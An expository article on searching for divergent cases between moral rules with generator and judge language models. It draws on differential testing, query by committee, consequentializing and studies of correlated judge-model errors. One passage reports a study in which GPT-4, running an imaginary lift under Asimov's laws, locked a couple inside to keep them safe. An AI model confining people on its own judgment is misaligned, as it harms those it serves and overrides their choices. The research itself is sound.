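# Using language models to find cases on which rival moral rules disagree

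## Cases on which moral rules disagree, and why to search for them by machine

A moral rule is a general statement about what people may and may not do. Two rules can give the same answer on every familiar example but opposite answers on one that nobody has tried. A divergent case briefly describes a situation and an action on which at least two rival rules, correctly applied, give different verdicts. Philosophers have long written such cases by hand. Language models, which are programs that generate text from written instructions, can now produce candidate cases in large numbers, and other models or formal versions of the rules can supply the verdicts.

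Promises are a convenient example because almost everyone agrees that people should keep them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) records that philosophers disagree about why, and so about when someone may break one. We can compare three candidate rules for answering the question "May I break this promise?"

- Rule A: you may break the promise if the person you promised releases you, and otherwise not.
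- Rule B: you may break it if doing so prevents serious harm, and otherwise not.
- Rule C: you may break it if doing so does more good than keeping it, and otherwise not.

All three rules are cruder than anything a philosopher would defend. T. M. Scanlon's Principle F, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes in full, requires people to do what they promised unless the other person consents or there is some "special justification". It therefore allows A's exception and something like B's. The crude versions are easier to compare. Here are four cases to try them on.

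1. You have promised to meet a friend for lunch. She is looking forward to it, and you have nothing better to do.
2. On the way to the same lunch you find an injured stranger who will get much worse without your help. You cannot reach your friend.
3. You promised a dying man, with nobody else present, that his piano would go to a certain school. He is now dead, and a different school would get slightly more use out of it.
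4. Your friend tells you that you need not come to lunch after all. You would enjoy the free hour, but she would miss your company a little more than you would enjoy the hour.

| Case | Rule A (release) | Rule B (serious harm) | Rule C (more good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ordinary lunch | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| 2. Injured stranger | forbidden | permitted | permitted |
| 3. Promise to the dead man | forbidden | forbidden | permitted |
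| 4. Release, with a slight loss | permitted | forbidden | forbidden |

Suppose you want to know which rule comes closest to your own view, and you answer "forbidden" to case 1. All three rules give that answer, so you can't eliminate any of them. Changing the lunch to a dinner and the friend to a cousin doesn't help, and neither would a thousand more cases of this kind. This is true even if you allow for occasional mistakes in your answers. An answer shifts the odds between two rules only to the extent that it is more likely under one than the other, and here it is equally likely under all three.

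If you answer "permitted" to case 2, you rule out A; if you answer "forbidden", only A is left. If B and C remain, case 3 is the only one of the four that can decide between them. Liberman (2020) similarly notes that most real theories of promising have no trouble with the paradigm case, in which the other person wants and expects the promised act and would suffer harm without it. Her argument for a new theory therefore starts from marginal cases.

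### Building a divergent case by hand

In *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) illustrates how to look for such cases by hand. He was arguing against G. E. Moore's view that the right act is always the one that produces the most good, which is roughly rule C extended to all conduct. Ross began with a case much like case 2, in which someone must choose between keeping a trivial appointment and helping the victims of an accident. He agreed that one should break the appointment. Moore's view implies this because helping does more good, but Ross saw that his own view implies it too, because relieving distress is the weightier duty here. The case therefore could not decide between the two views.

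So Ross changed the numbers, so that keeping a promise to one person produces 1,000 units of good and another act produces 1,001 units for someone to whom you have promised nothing, with all other consequences equal. On Moore's view you must break the promise, and Ross thought that hardly anyone would accept this on reflection.

Defenders of Moore's view replied that the other consequences are never equal, since every kept promise strengthens people's trust in promises and every broken one weakens it. On their account, keeping the promise yields 1,000 + *x* and breaking it yields 1,001 − *y*, so the two rules agree after all. Ross repaired the case by raising the immediate good of breaking the promise to 1,000 + *x* + *y* + *z*, where *z* can be any positive amount, however small. Subtracting *y* for the lost trust leaves 1,000 + *x* + *z*, which is still *z* more than keeping the promise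 yields. He then removed the effect on trust by imagining two men dying alone together, one of whom has made the other a promise. Later critics of utilitarianism used deathbeds and desert islands for the same purpose, and case 3 is of this kind.

Ross in effect proposed a case, learned from an opponent that the rules did not really disagree on it, and altered it until they did. He also saw that ordinary examples were not enough. Even if a large variety of typical right acts turned out to produce the most good, he wrote, that would fall far short of proving that being right and producing the most good always go together.

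The procedure works, but it is slow and depends on one person's ingenuity. Ross compared only one pair of views, whereas twenty rules make 190 pairs. He also judged his cases himself, and suspected that anyone who disagreed about the dying men had not thought about what a promise is. Even readers who share his verdicts may want cases from someone with less of a stake in the result.

### Differential testing

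Software engineers have a method for a similar problem. Testing a program requires an input and a way to tell whether the output is right, but for a complicated program nobody may know the right output beforehand. Whatever separates correct behaviour from incorrect is called an "oracle", and Barr, Harman and colleagues survey attempts to solve this problem in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*.

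*Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes a way to find bugs without working out what each test program should print. McKeeman and his colleagues at the computer maker DIGITAL used it to test C compilers, which translate C source code into machine instructions. They generated test programs at random, gave each one to several compilers and compared the results. If one compiler's result differed from the rest, a person had a reason to look. They found, for example, that one compiler treated the condition `if (1.1)` as false, although in C any nonzero number counts as true.

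A difference of this kind can reveal a bug without showing which program has it. Most of the bugs found at DIGITAL were in the compilers used for comparison, not in the company's own. To measure compiler quality, McKeeman suggested the working assumption that the majority is right, leaving the makers of an outvoted compiler to fix the bug or prove the majority wrong. Two compilers can also differ and both be correct, because the C Standard leaves the behavior of certain constructions open.

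The method has since spread. Gulzar, Zhu and Han, in *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing*, describe its use at Google, where engineers run two versions of a program on the same input. Rao, Ramananandro and colleagues (2024), in *DIFFSPEC*, had a language model write the tests from the specification, the source code and records of past bugs. For eBPF, a system that runs small programs inside an operating system's core, they obtained 1,901 tests on which the implementations differed. Those tests led to at least four distinct confirmed bugs. A long list of disagreements can therefore contain very few separate discoveries. McKeeman had also noticed that random testing finds the same bug again and again until someone fixes it. Rao and colleagues add that a difference may point to a fault in the specification instead of in any program.

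Moral rules differ from compilers in an important way. Two C compilers are supposed to do the same job, so a difference between them is unwelcome, but rules A, B and C do not implement a shared specification. Anyone who proposes B as a rival to A expects them to disagree on some cases, and the search is meant to find those disagreements, which are not bugs. Majority voting is also uninformative here. Rule A is alone in its verdict on case 2 and rule C is alone in its verdict on case 3, but this is not evidence against either rule. One could change the majority at will by adding another rule that resembles B.

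However, a person or a model has to apply each rule to each case, and can misapply it. Someone who assumes in case 3 that the dead man "would not have minded" may record that rule A permits the change of school, though nobody has released anyone. The record then shows A and B in conflict when they agree. A false divergence is a recorded disagreement that comes from an error in judging or a flaw in the case, not from the rules. If two readers apply the same rule to the same case and return different verdicts, either one of them has made a mistake or the wording is unclear. Comparing their verdicts therefore serves the original purpose of differential testing, which was to warn engineers of such problems.

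False divergences matter more when true ones are rare, and research on comparing programs gives reason to expect that they are. *Mokav* (Etemadi, Su and colleagues, 2024) defines a difference-exposing test for two programs *P* and *Q* as an input *x* for which *P*(*x*) ≠ *Q*(*x*), and notes that such inputs can be rare among an enormous number of possible inputs. *Towards Differential Program Analysis* (2003) notes that finding one is undecidable in general, meaning that no procedure can do it for every pair of programs, and uses heuristic searches instead.

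McKeeman's answer to the rarity of disagreements was to run many tests, since a computer can run millions and people need to look only at the few where the results differ. This works less well when the verdicts come from a language model, which makes mistakes. Suppose, to illustrate the problem with invented figures, that one case in a thousand truly separates two rules, and that errors in judging produce a false disagreement on one case in a hundred. A search of a thousand cases would then return about ten false disagreements for each real one. Running more cases would not improve that ratio, so the search needs some direction.

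### Query by committee

Machine learning offers a way to measure how informative a divergent case is. *Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) considers a learner that chooses which questions to ask a teacher. The hypotheses that fit all the answers so far form a set called the version space. If a question splits that set into fractions *p* and 1 − *p*, according to the answer each hypothesis predicts, the teacher's reply is expected to provide −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*) bits of information. This is zero when all the hypotheses agree and reaches its maximum of one bit when they divide evenly.

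The simplest example Seung and colleagues give is the game of high-low, in which the learner has to locate a hidden number between 0 and 1. Questions chosen at random soon tend to fall outside the interval still in doubt, where the answer is already known, so the average error shrinks only in inverse proportion to the number of questions. If each question instead halves the interval, ten questions reduce it to less than a thousandth. For most problems nobody can compute the halfway point, so Seung and colleagues draw a committee of hypotheses at random from the version space and look for an input that splits the committee evenly. Freund, Seung and colleagues (1992) later showed in *Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee* that even with a committee of two the error falls exponentially, provided that the average information per question stays above some fixed positive amount.

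In the promise example, with the three rules equally likely at the start, the formula gives case 1 a value of 0 bits. Each of the other three cases separates one rule from the other two, which gives it a value of about 0.92 bits. But once you have answered case 2, case 4 adds no information, because both cases separate A from B and C.

That last result assumes, as Seung and colleagues state, that the truth is one of the hypotheses under consideration. Nobody can guarantee this in ethics. Many people, including, I suspect, most readers, would permit breaking the promise in both case 2 and case 4, and no rule in the table allows both.

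 A case that looks redundant by the formula can therefore show that the list itself lacks a rule.

Seung and colleagues also describe a practical drawback. Their committee screened random inputs until one provoked disagreement, and the waiting time grew as the inverse of the learner's remaining error, so the wait was longer when the surviving hypotheses were more alike. They thought that methods that construct questions directly might be faster. Asking a language model to write a case that separates rule B from rule C is one such method.

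### The search loop

A machine search for divergent cases puts these pieces together in five steps.

1. Write the rules. Each candidate rule needs a wording that gives a verdict on a case: permitted, forbidden, or not settled by the rule. Rule B needs some account of "serious" harm. Case 4 raises a subtler problem, since on some views a release ends the promise and leaves nothing to break. The table above counts staying away as breaking it, and the rules should state that convention.

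2. Obtain verdicts. A judge model, which is a language model that reads a rule and a case and returns the rule's verdict, can do this, or a program can compute the verdict from a formal version of the rule. This step comes before any large-scale generation because one should first try the judges on cases with known verdicts, such as the four in the table.

3. Generate cases. Another language model, the generator, writes them from a seed, the material that starts it off: a pair of rules, perhaps, or a topic. Researchers already give models a similar job when they have them write test questions for other models, known as model-written evaluations.

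4. Filter. Most of what comes back will be of no use. The filter removes cases on which the rules agree, false divergences, near-copies of cases already found, and stories too muddled for anyone to judge.

5. Use what is left. People give their own verdicts on the surviving cases, much as scientists test rival models of perception on inputs chosen to divide them, called controversial stimuli. Their answers may eliminate a rule or show that it needs rewriting.

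Rewriting the rules leads back to the first step. Someone who permits breaking the promise in cases 2 and 4 but forbids it in cases 1 and 3 could merge A and B into a single rule with two exceptions, release and serious harm. The merged rule fits all four answers, but so will other rules that nobody has written down yet. The next round of the search has to find a case on which they disagree.

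## Writing the candidate rules so that they can be compared

Rules A, B and C fit on one line each, but even they needed a convention about whether you can still break a promise after being released from it. The rules people want to compare are usually vaguer, and two careful readers can apply the same one differently. Most of the work of writing these rules goes into removing that ambiguity, so that verdicts differ only because the rules do.

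### Where candidates come from

Moral philosophers have already written some rival rules quite precisely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes two theories about when you may favour yourself over other people. Self/other utilitarianism forbids an act only if some alternative is better both overall and for everyone except you. Schefflerian utilitarianism replaces the overall total with one in which your own welfare counts ten times as much as anyone else's. If you have one aspirin and a severe headache, and a stranger has a mild headache, both theories let you take the aspirin or give it away. But the theories disagree if you have two tablets and need both to relieve your pain, while two strangers in equal pain need only one each. Giving the tablets away is better overall and better for others, so self/other utilitarianism forbids you to keep them, while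 Schefflerian utilitarianism permits it.

Successive drafts of a policy are also candidates, so anyone revising a policy can compare its old and new wordings as engineers compare two versions of a program. A single sentence can supply two candidates if people read it in two ways. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "minimize harm", which a model might take to cover only physical harm or also emotional and reputational harm.

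You can also work backwards from choices people have already made. Developers of language models collect records of people choosing between two responses, but the records leave out the reasons. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) looks for a short list of principles, called a constitution, from which a language model can reproduce as many of the choices as possible. A model proposes principles that might explain the choices. The procedure then groups similar principles, keeps one from each group, tests those against the records and drops the ones that do badly.

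Different lists of principles can fit the same records about equally well. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) ran the procedure on the same conversations with two different models. DeepSeek v3.1 Chat produced principles about personal relationships and showing understanding, while GPT-4o mini produced ones about inviting elaboration and giving practical advice. The two lists correctly predicted 65.7% and 66.0% of the choices held back for testing. They may well be wrong about different choices, which would make them good lists to search for cases of disagreement.

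### What a comparable rule has to fix

Each case has to name the action being judged, because a verdict applies to one action. *Going Algorithmic*, a book chapter on rewriting moral theories, discusses Andrew Oldenquist's claim that we can redescribe almost any action as the consequence of another. Lying, for instance, becomes a consequence of speaking in a certain way. The chapter rejects this as an account of what a consequence is, but different descriptions of an action can still lead to different verdicts. If the case doesn't name the action, one judge may permit it as "answering her question" while another forbids it as "lying to her."

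Some rules also depend on what else the person could have done, so nobody can apply them to a case that leaves out the alternatives. Brown (2011) invents one in *Consequentialize This* that permits an act if it produces at least 0.8 times as much well-being as every alternative. When the alternatives produce 100 and 60 units, the rule permits an act that produces 80. If the second alternative produces 120 instead of 60, the threshold rises from 80 to 96 and the rule forbids the same act.

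The candidates also need a common set of verdicts: "permitted", "forbidden" and "not settled". The first two can also express requirements, since a rule requires an act if it forbids refraining from it. The third is easy to overlook. "Do not lie", for example, has no bearing on parking across a neighbour's drive. If a judge records "permitted" because the rule contains no objection, the rule will appear to conflict with any rule that forbids parking there. Pairs in which one rule forbids an act and the other doesn't address it are worth counting separately, because the two rules don't contradict each other. A case that omits a fact the rule needs is a different problem, and someone should add the fact.

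A rule is silent on cases outside its scope, meaning whose actions it covers and in what circumstances. For example, a rule about promises may or may not cover a promise made at gunpoint. He et al. note that Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on written principles, does not explicitly check whether a principle applies to the situation.

Exceptions raise a similar difficulty. Scanlon's "special justification" leaves the list of exceptions open, and two readers will fill it in differently. To compare the rule with others, you have to close the list, even if the result is cruder and less flexible. He et al. point out that lawmakers sometimes choose broad wording on purpose, because it adapts to circumstances nobody foresaw. The closed version is therefore one reading of the original rule, and a case that counts against this reading may not count against the original.

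A rule with several parts must also state which part wins when they conflict. Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics are ranked, so the Second Law gives way to the First and the Third gives way to both. But this ranking does not settle conflicts within the First Law, which forbids a robot both to injure people and to let them come to harm. Such a conflict arose when He et al. put GPT-4 in charge of an imaginary lift under these laws. A couple who had not heard about a lockdown against a deadly virus wanted to go to the lobby, and the model locked them in the lift to keep them safe. After a further message that some time had passed, it released them because continued confinement risked doing more harm than good.

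### Two versions of "avoid causing harm"

"Avoid causing harm" leaves almost all of these questions open. Here are two candidates that a judge could apply:

- Rule N (narrow): an action is forbidden if the person acting has good reason to expect it to cause someone else bodily injury, illness or death.
- Rule W (wide): an action is forbidden if the person acting has good reason to expect it to cause someone else bodily injury, illness, death, lasting distress, or loss of reputation or income.

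The two rules are otherwise the same. The prohibition does not apply if the affected person has agreed to the action, or if the action spares that person a worse harm. Benefits to anyone else never excuse a harm. Both rules permit all other actions, and neither settles whether someone may fail to act.

| Action | Rule N | Rule W |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing a stranger down the stairs | forbidden | forbidden |
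| Removing an unconscious patient's burst appendix | permitted | permitted |
| Publishing an accurate review that will cost a restaurant owner income | permitted | forbidden |
| Walking past a drowning swimmer | not settled | not settled |

The wordings differ only in what counts as harm, so we know why the rules disagree about the review. If you think the review is acceptable, that is evidence against rule W, or at least a reason to add an exception for telling the truth. If the rules had also treated benefits to others differently, they might have disagreed about the review for either reason, since it helps other diners.

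A judge still has to decide what counts as "good reason to expect", and no wording removes every such decision, but rewriting helps. He et al. tested two remedies, revising ambiguous rules and giving interpreters instructions on how to read them. On 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, each remedy significantly reduced disagreement among a panel of interpreters. Such agreement shows that a rule is clear, but not that it captures what its author meant. A panel could apply both N and W consistently, even though at most one of them is the intended meaning of "avoid causing harm".

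### From a list of principles to a verdict

Many candidates are lists of principles, and a list does not determine a verdict until you specify how to combine its principles. Suppose your list is "keep your promises", "do not let down people who are counting on you" and "help people in serious danger". In the case of the injured stranger, the first two principles count against missing lunch and the third counts in favour. A majority vote therefore forbids you to help, whereas putting serious danger first allows it. The majority vote also counts much the same consideration twice, since the principles about promises and about letting people down overlap.

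Clifford and colleagues separate three jobs that earlier work tended to combine. A *discoverer* proposes the principles. An *annotator* applies each principle to each pair of responses and records which response it favours, or that the principle does not apply. An *executor* turns the principles into a final choice. It may be a fixed formula, such as a majority vote over the annotator's records, or a language model that reads the whole list and decides.

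Clifford and colleagues tried this on three collections of human choices between chatbot responses, using six models. They also tested a refinement procedure, which discards principles that rarely apply or predict poorly. For middling principles, it shows the discoverer where they succeed and fail, and then rewrites them. The rewritten principles often contain explicit exceptions, such as one that favours concrete details "except when the prompt requests brevity or a simplified format". The table gives average rates of agreement.

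| Comparison | Original principles | Refined principles |
|---|---|---|
| Final choice: language model and majority vote | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Votes on single principles: two different models | 72.2% | 73.0% |
| Votes on single principles: one model, run repeatedly | 80.5% | – |

The paper's introduction gives 73.0% as the agreement between different models using the original principles, while the detailed tables give 72.2%. Choosing at random between the two responses would produce agreement half the time. Changing only the executor, with the list kept fixed, altered more than a quarter of the final choices. Refinement reduced this to a little over a fifth, although the margins of error, about four points either way, overlap.

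Refinement did much less to make different models read a principle the same way. Their agreement on whether a principle applied at all fell from 82.8% to 80.9%. Clifford and colleagues suggest that the refined principles are less ambiguous but more complex. An exception that settles one question also adds another clause to interpret. The weakest model accounts for much of the drop in agreement.

They also conclude that a substantial part of the disagreement between models reflects real differences in interpretation. I would put more emphasis on each model's own inconsistency. Different models disagreed on about 28% of votes, but a single model disagreed with itself on about 20%. By simple subtraction, changing the model accounts for about 8 of those 28 percentage points.

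With the original principles, the language model matched the human choices more often than the majority vote did, by 64.5% to 60.7%. After refinement the difference nearly disappeared, at 65.5% to 64.6%. Clifford and colleagues explain the early advantage by the model's ability to fill gaps in a vague list from its own preferences. This helps to predict choices but makes rules harder to compare, because the verdict then comes partly from the model. Most of their principles concern the quality of a chatbot's answer, so the percentages may not carry over to moral rules, though a model would probably still fill gaps in those rules.

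A search therefore tests a rule together with whoever or whatever applies it. To compare two rules, you should use the same judge model, instructions and method of combining principles for both, and record them all. You can then repeat the comparison with a different judge. If the conflict disappears, it may have come from an error by one of the judges or from wording that needs tightening in both rules.

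### Rules that no case can separate

Two rules are extensionally equivalent if they give the same verdict on every possible case. For example, "you may break a promise only if the other person releases you" and "you must keep a promise unless the other person releases you" are equivalent, so a search for a case that separates them will never find one.

Philosophers have argued that much less obvious pairs are equivalent. On consequentialist theories such as Moore's, an act is right if no alternative has a better outcome. Philosophers call turning another theory into a consequentialist one *consequentializing*, and James Dreier proposed a recipe for it in 1993. You take the features of an action that the theory treats as relevant and count them as part of the action's outcome.

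The consequentialist counterpart of the rule "never break a promise" ranks outcomes by the number of broken promises, fewest first, and uses other goods only to break ties. In Ross's case of the 1,001 units, both the original rule and its counterpart forbid breaking the promise.

But suppose that Abe can prevent Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own. The original rule still forbids this, while its consequentialist counterpart requires it, because one broken promise is better than two. Giving Abe's promises extra weight would not help. *Going Algorithmic* explains, with a similar example, that Bert and Carl would then have to break their own promises if that were needed for Abe to keep his. The usual solution is to give each person a separate ranking of outcomes, in which breaking one's own promise is worse than any number of broken promises by others. Consequentializers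 revise the counterpart in ways like this until it agrees with the original rule in every case.

Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, argues that any plausible non-consequentialist theory has a counterpart of this kind. Dreier later defended a similar claim, the Extensional Equivalence Thesis. Brown disagrees. He writes *R*ᵢ(*A*) for the options that a theory permits person *i* to choose from a finite set *A*. A theory is consequentialist, on his definition, if there is exactly one complete ranking of outcomes such that *R*ᵢ(*A*) always consists of the top-ranked options in *A*. He proves that this is equivalent to three conditions, each of which some familiar kind of theory violates:

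- Agent neutrality: *R*ᵢ(*A*) = *R*ⱼ(*A*) for any two people *i* and *j*. This fails if I must not violate a right even to stop you from violating one.
- No moral dilemmas: *R*ᵢ(*A*) is never empty. This fails if a theory absolutely forbids violating rights and someone cannot avoid violating one.
- Dominance: if *x* and *y* are both available in *A* and in *B*, and the theory permits *x* but not *y* in *A*, then it does not permit *y* in *B*. The 0.8 rule fails here. It permits 100 and forbids 80 when 120 is available, but permits both when the third option is 60.

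Many defenders of consequentializing reply by accepting a separate ranking for each person, which Brown thinks abandons the idea of a single good that everyone should maximize. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dreier replies that theories with moral dilemmas are implausible anyway, while Martin Peterson allows circular rankings, in which every option ranks below another. *Consequentializing moral dilemmas* offers at least five constructions for theories with dilemmas. Much of this dispute is about what may count as consequentialism, and researchers can search for divergent cases without settling that question.

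Brown's conditions also help the search. If one rule satisfies dominance and another violates it, the two cannot be equivalent. They must disagree on at least one of the two option sets that show the violation, so the search can start with those sets.

When two rules are equivalent, people's verdicts cannot support one over the other. Dreier regards such theories as two notations for one view, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Others think the theories still differ in what they explain. Ross, for example, held that breaking a promise is bad because it is wrong, while a consequentialist has to say that it is wrong because it is bad. Verdicts about cases cannot settle this dispute, so you can keep just one of the two rules for the search.

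Software testers have a similar problem. In mutation testing, they make small changes to a program and check whether their tests detect them. Each altered program is a *mutant*, and a test "kills" it by exposing a difference in behaviour. Some mutants are equivalent to the original, meaning they behave exactly like it, so no test can kill them. For example, a loop that counts up from 0 in steps of one does the same thing whether it continues while `i < 10` or while `i != 10`, provided nothing else changes `i`. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (Shu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that between 4% and 39% of mutants are equivalent. Program equivalence is undecidable, so no method can detect all of them.

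Shu and colleagues tested language models on 3,302 pairs of Java programs and 1,088 pairs of C programs, and found that the models detected equivalent mutants better overall than older methods did. The best results came from models that they had trained further on labelled pairs, and models that relied on instructions alone did worse. A model could similarly flag moral rules that look equivalent, but that would not prove that they are equivalent.

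Failing to find a case on which two rules disagree does not prove that they are equivalent. Suppose two rules differ on one in 10,000 of the cases that a generator writes. The chance that 1,000 independent cases all miss the difference is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. Even if the judges make no mistakes, 1,000 agreements in a row show only, with 95% confidence, that the rules differ on fewer than about 0.3% of the cases this generator writes. This bound does not cover cases the generator never writes. A generator that wrote only about lunch appointments would never produce the promise to the dying man, and rules B and C might look identical. Proving equivalence requires an argument from the wording of the rules, or from formal versions of them.

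One valid divergent case proves that two rules differ. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025) describes a workflow in which engineers review only the tests that the system produces. Each test has already killed any mutant they consult alongside it, meaning that it has distinguished the altered code from the original, so they never have to examine an equivalent mutant. Likewise, people who judge only divergent cases never have to examine an equivalent pair of rules. Such a pair still wastes computing time, but a limit on the number of cases per pair can contain this. When the search reaches that limit, the honest entry in the record is "no difference found", together with the number of cases, the generator and the judge.

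## Getting verdicts from judge models and measuring disagreement

Once each rule is clearly worded, a judge model can apply it to thousands of cases, but some of its verdicts will be wrong. A wrong verdict can make two rules appear to disagree, and the search keeps only cases with conflicting verdicts, so these mistakes become concentrated in the results. It is therefore better to build and test the judge before generating cases in bulk.

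### How a few wrong verdicts fill the results

Suppose two rules truly disagree on 200 of 10,000 cases, or 2%. A judge model gives a verdict of "permitted" or "forbidden" for each case under each rule, and each verdict has an independent 5% chance of being wrong.

On the 9,800 cases where the rules agree, a conflict appears if exactly one of the two verdicts is wrong. The chance of this is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.5%, which produces 931 false divergences. On the 200 divergent cases, a conflict appears if both verdicts are right or both are wrong. The chance of this is 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, which gives 181 cases. You keep 1,112 cases, and about 16% of them are real divergences.

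Taking the majority of three independent readings for each verdict reduces the error rate from 5% to about 0.7%, because the majority is wrong only if at least two readings are wrong (3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³).

| Independent readings per verdict | Verdicts wrong | False divergences kept | Real ones kept | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 931 | 181 | 16% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 141 | 197 | 58% |
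| 5 | 0.1% | 23 | 200 | 90% |

The share also depends on how often the rules really diverge. If they diverged on 20% of the cases instead of 2%, a single reading per verdict would already give a share of about 70%. A generator that produces divergent cases more often can therefore help as much as a better judge.

If two rules disagree on 2% of cases and each verdict comes from a single reading, at least half of the kept cases are real disagreements only if the judge's error rate is no more than about 1%. You can check this on cases with known verdicts. If the judge gets 300 of them right in a row, you can be 95% confident that its error rate on cases of that kind is below 1%, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The test needs to include borderline cases, such as a prank that leaves someone shaken and slightly bruised, because the generator will write cases like that. A test made up only of obvious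 cases, such as pushing someone down the stairs, would underestimate the judge's error rate on them.

The assumption that a judge's mistakes are independent may fail in two ways. First, a judge might make the same mistake about both rules. If it takes the stranger's injury in the lunch case to be trivial, it will wrongly return "forbidden" for both rule B (serious harm) and rule C (more good), so no false divergence appears. This is another reason to use the same judge for both rules. Second, a judge can make the same mistake every time you ask about one rule, which is a more serious problem.

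### Asking the same model again

A model that counts a missed train as "serious harm" will probably do so every time it reads the case. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, estimated how often such errors recur. They asked each model several times to pick the better of two responses in each of 419 deliberately difficult examples. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, high enough for the answers to vary.

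The correlation between the errors was between 0.94 and 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and between 0.66 and 0.71 for the MiniMax models, where 0 would mean that the errors were independent and 1 that they always coincided. A formula that assumed independent votes mispredicted the majority's accuracy by a median of 7.8 percentage points. A corrected formula, which lets the chance of error vary from one question to the next, was off by only 0.8 points.

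If we apply the corrected formula to the example above, with an average error rate of 5% and a correlation of 0.7, the majority of three readings is still wrong about 4.8% of the time. Tripling the number of readings therefore raises the share of real divergences from 16% to only 17%, rather than to 58%.

More readings make a verdict steadier. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that, on average, 11 readings were needed for the majority verdict to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict of 50 readings. But the majority verdict is only the model's usual answer, which may be wrong. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) describes judges that were highly repeatable but also severely biased by the position of the responses. For example, a judge that always picked the first response would be perfectly repeatable. A judge applying a single rule might similarly tend to choose the first verdict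 on the list, so it is worth changing the order of the options between readings.

A few repeats still help find unstable verdicts. If three verdicts for the same rule and case split two to one, a person should review the case before it enters the results.

### Adding judges from other developers

Another idea is to use models from several companies, in the hope that they make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families. The judges decided whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. This is quite similar to deciding whether a rule covers a case. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority answer of 100 people.

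To express the overlap between the judges' errors, he used a standard formula for the effective number of votes:

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Here *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the formula gives 2.18. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the pairs, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On a second collection of sentences, the best judge outperformed the panel, 84.2% to 77.7%.

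Even unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time. Accuracy may be higher on clear cases, because Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed.

Even accurate judge models tend to make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choices between two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, which makes their three votes equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Across all the leading models they tested, judges from different companies shared errors about as much as three Gemini models did. The correlation was only 0.07 between leading models and small open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download. However, a panel that mixed the two kinds was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading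 models alone.

Two other papers also suggest that judge models share errors. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) found that the majority verdict of five judges did no better than the best single judge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested language models on items where a cheaper kind of automatic judge had been most confidently wrong. The language models gave the same wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts, compared with about 50% expected without shared errors.

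A shared error can also hide a real divergence. He et al. found that all five of their judges tended to read rules broadly when not told how to interpret them. A panel with that tendency might stretch rule N, which covers only bodily harm, to include distress. Its verdicts under N would then match its verdicts under rule W in a case where the rules actually diverge, and nobody would notice.

A second judge is therefore better used to flag doubtful verdicts. You can choose the judge that does best on the known cases and have a model from another family check its verdicts on the cases you keep. If they return different verdicts for the same rule, a person should read the case. If they agree, you have somewhat more reason to trust the result, but much less than two independent verdicts would give you.

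The measured failure rate also depends on how many judges must object before a response counts as a failure. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, had three judges check whether five OpenAI models followed the company's published rules. On the most contested scenarios, all five models failed together 9.7% of the time when a majority of judges had to object, and 49.4% of the time when one objection was enough.

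### One rule per call, or all of them together

Giving a judge model all the rules in one prompt reduces the number of calls, but the other rules in the prompt can change how the model interprets each one. For twenty rules and 1,000 cases, this takes 1,000 calls instead of the 20,000 needed to ask about each rule separately.

*Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) measured disagreement using 57 short rules, simplified from the document in which OpenAI describes how its models should behave. Six judge models read 500 scenarios, each with a user's message and an AI system's reply, and decided whether the reply broke the rules. The judges were Olmo-3-32B, Gemma-4-31B, GPT-OSS-120B, Muse-Glimmer-30B, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. Each could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure", and Liao and colleagues repeated every call five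 times.

In one scenario, a tired parent demands a simple answer on whether a 10-year-old can safely take melatonin to sleep. The assistant gives typical doses and says it would probably try the drug. When asked only about the rule against regulated advice, Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation because the reply recommended a medicine for a particular child. When given all 57 rules, the same model noted that the reply didn't advise seeing a doctor but found no violation.

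Depending on the judge, between 64.9% and 78.9% of the rules showed a statistically significant shift between the two settings. Nearly all the shifts were towards leniency, with the judge finding fewer violations of a rule when it appeared among the others. Many of the largest shifts involved style rules, such as "Be warm", but some involved rules that OpenAI ranks as most important, including one about preventing imminent harm.

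To measure the effect on the whole set, Liao and colleagues scored "yes" as 1, "unsure" as ½ and "no" as 0. Breaking any rule breaks the set, so the verdict on the set should equal the highest score among the single rules:

*Y*(set) = max *Y*(rule)

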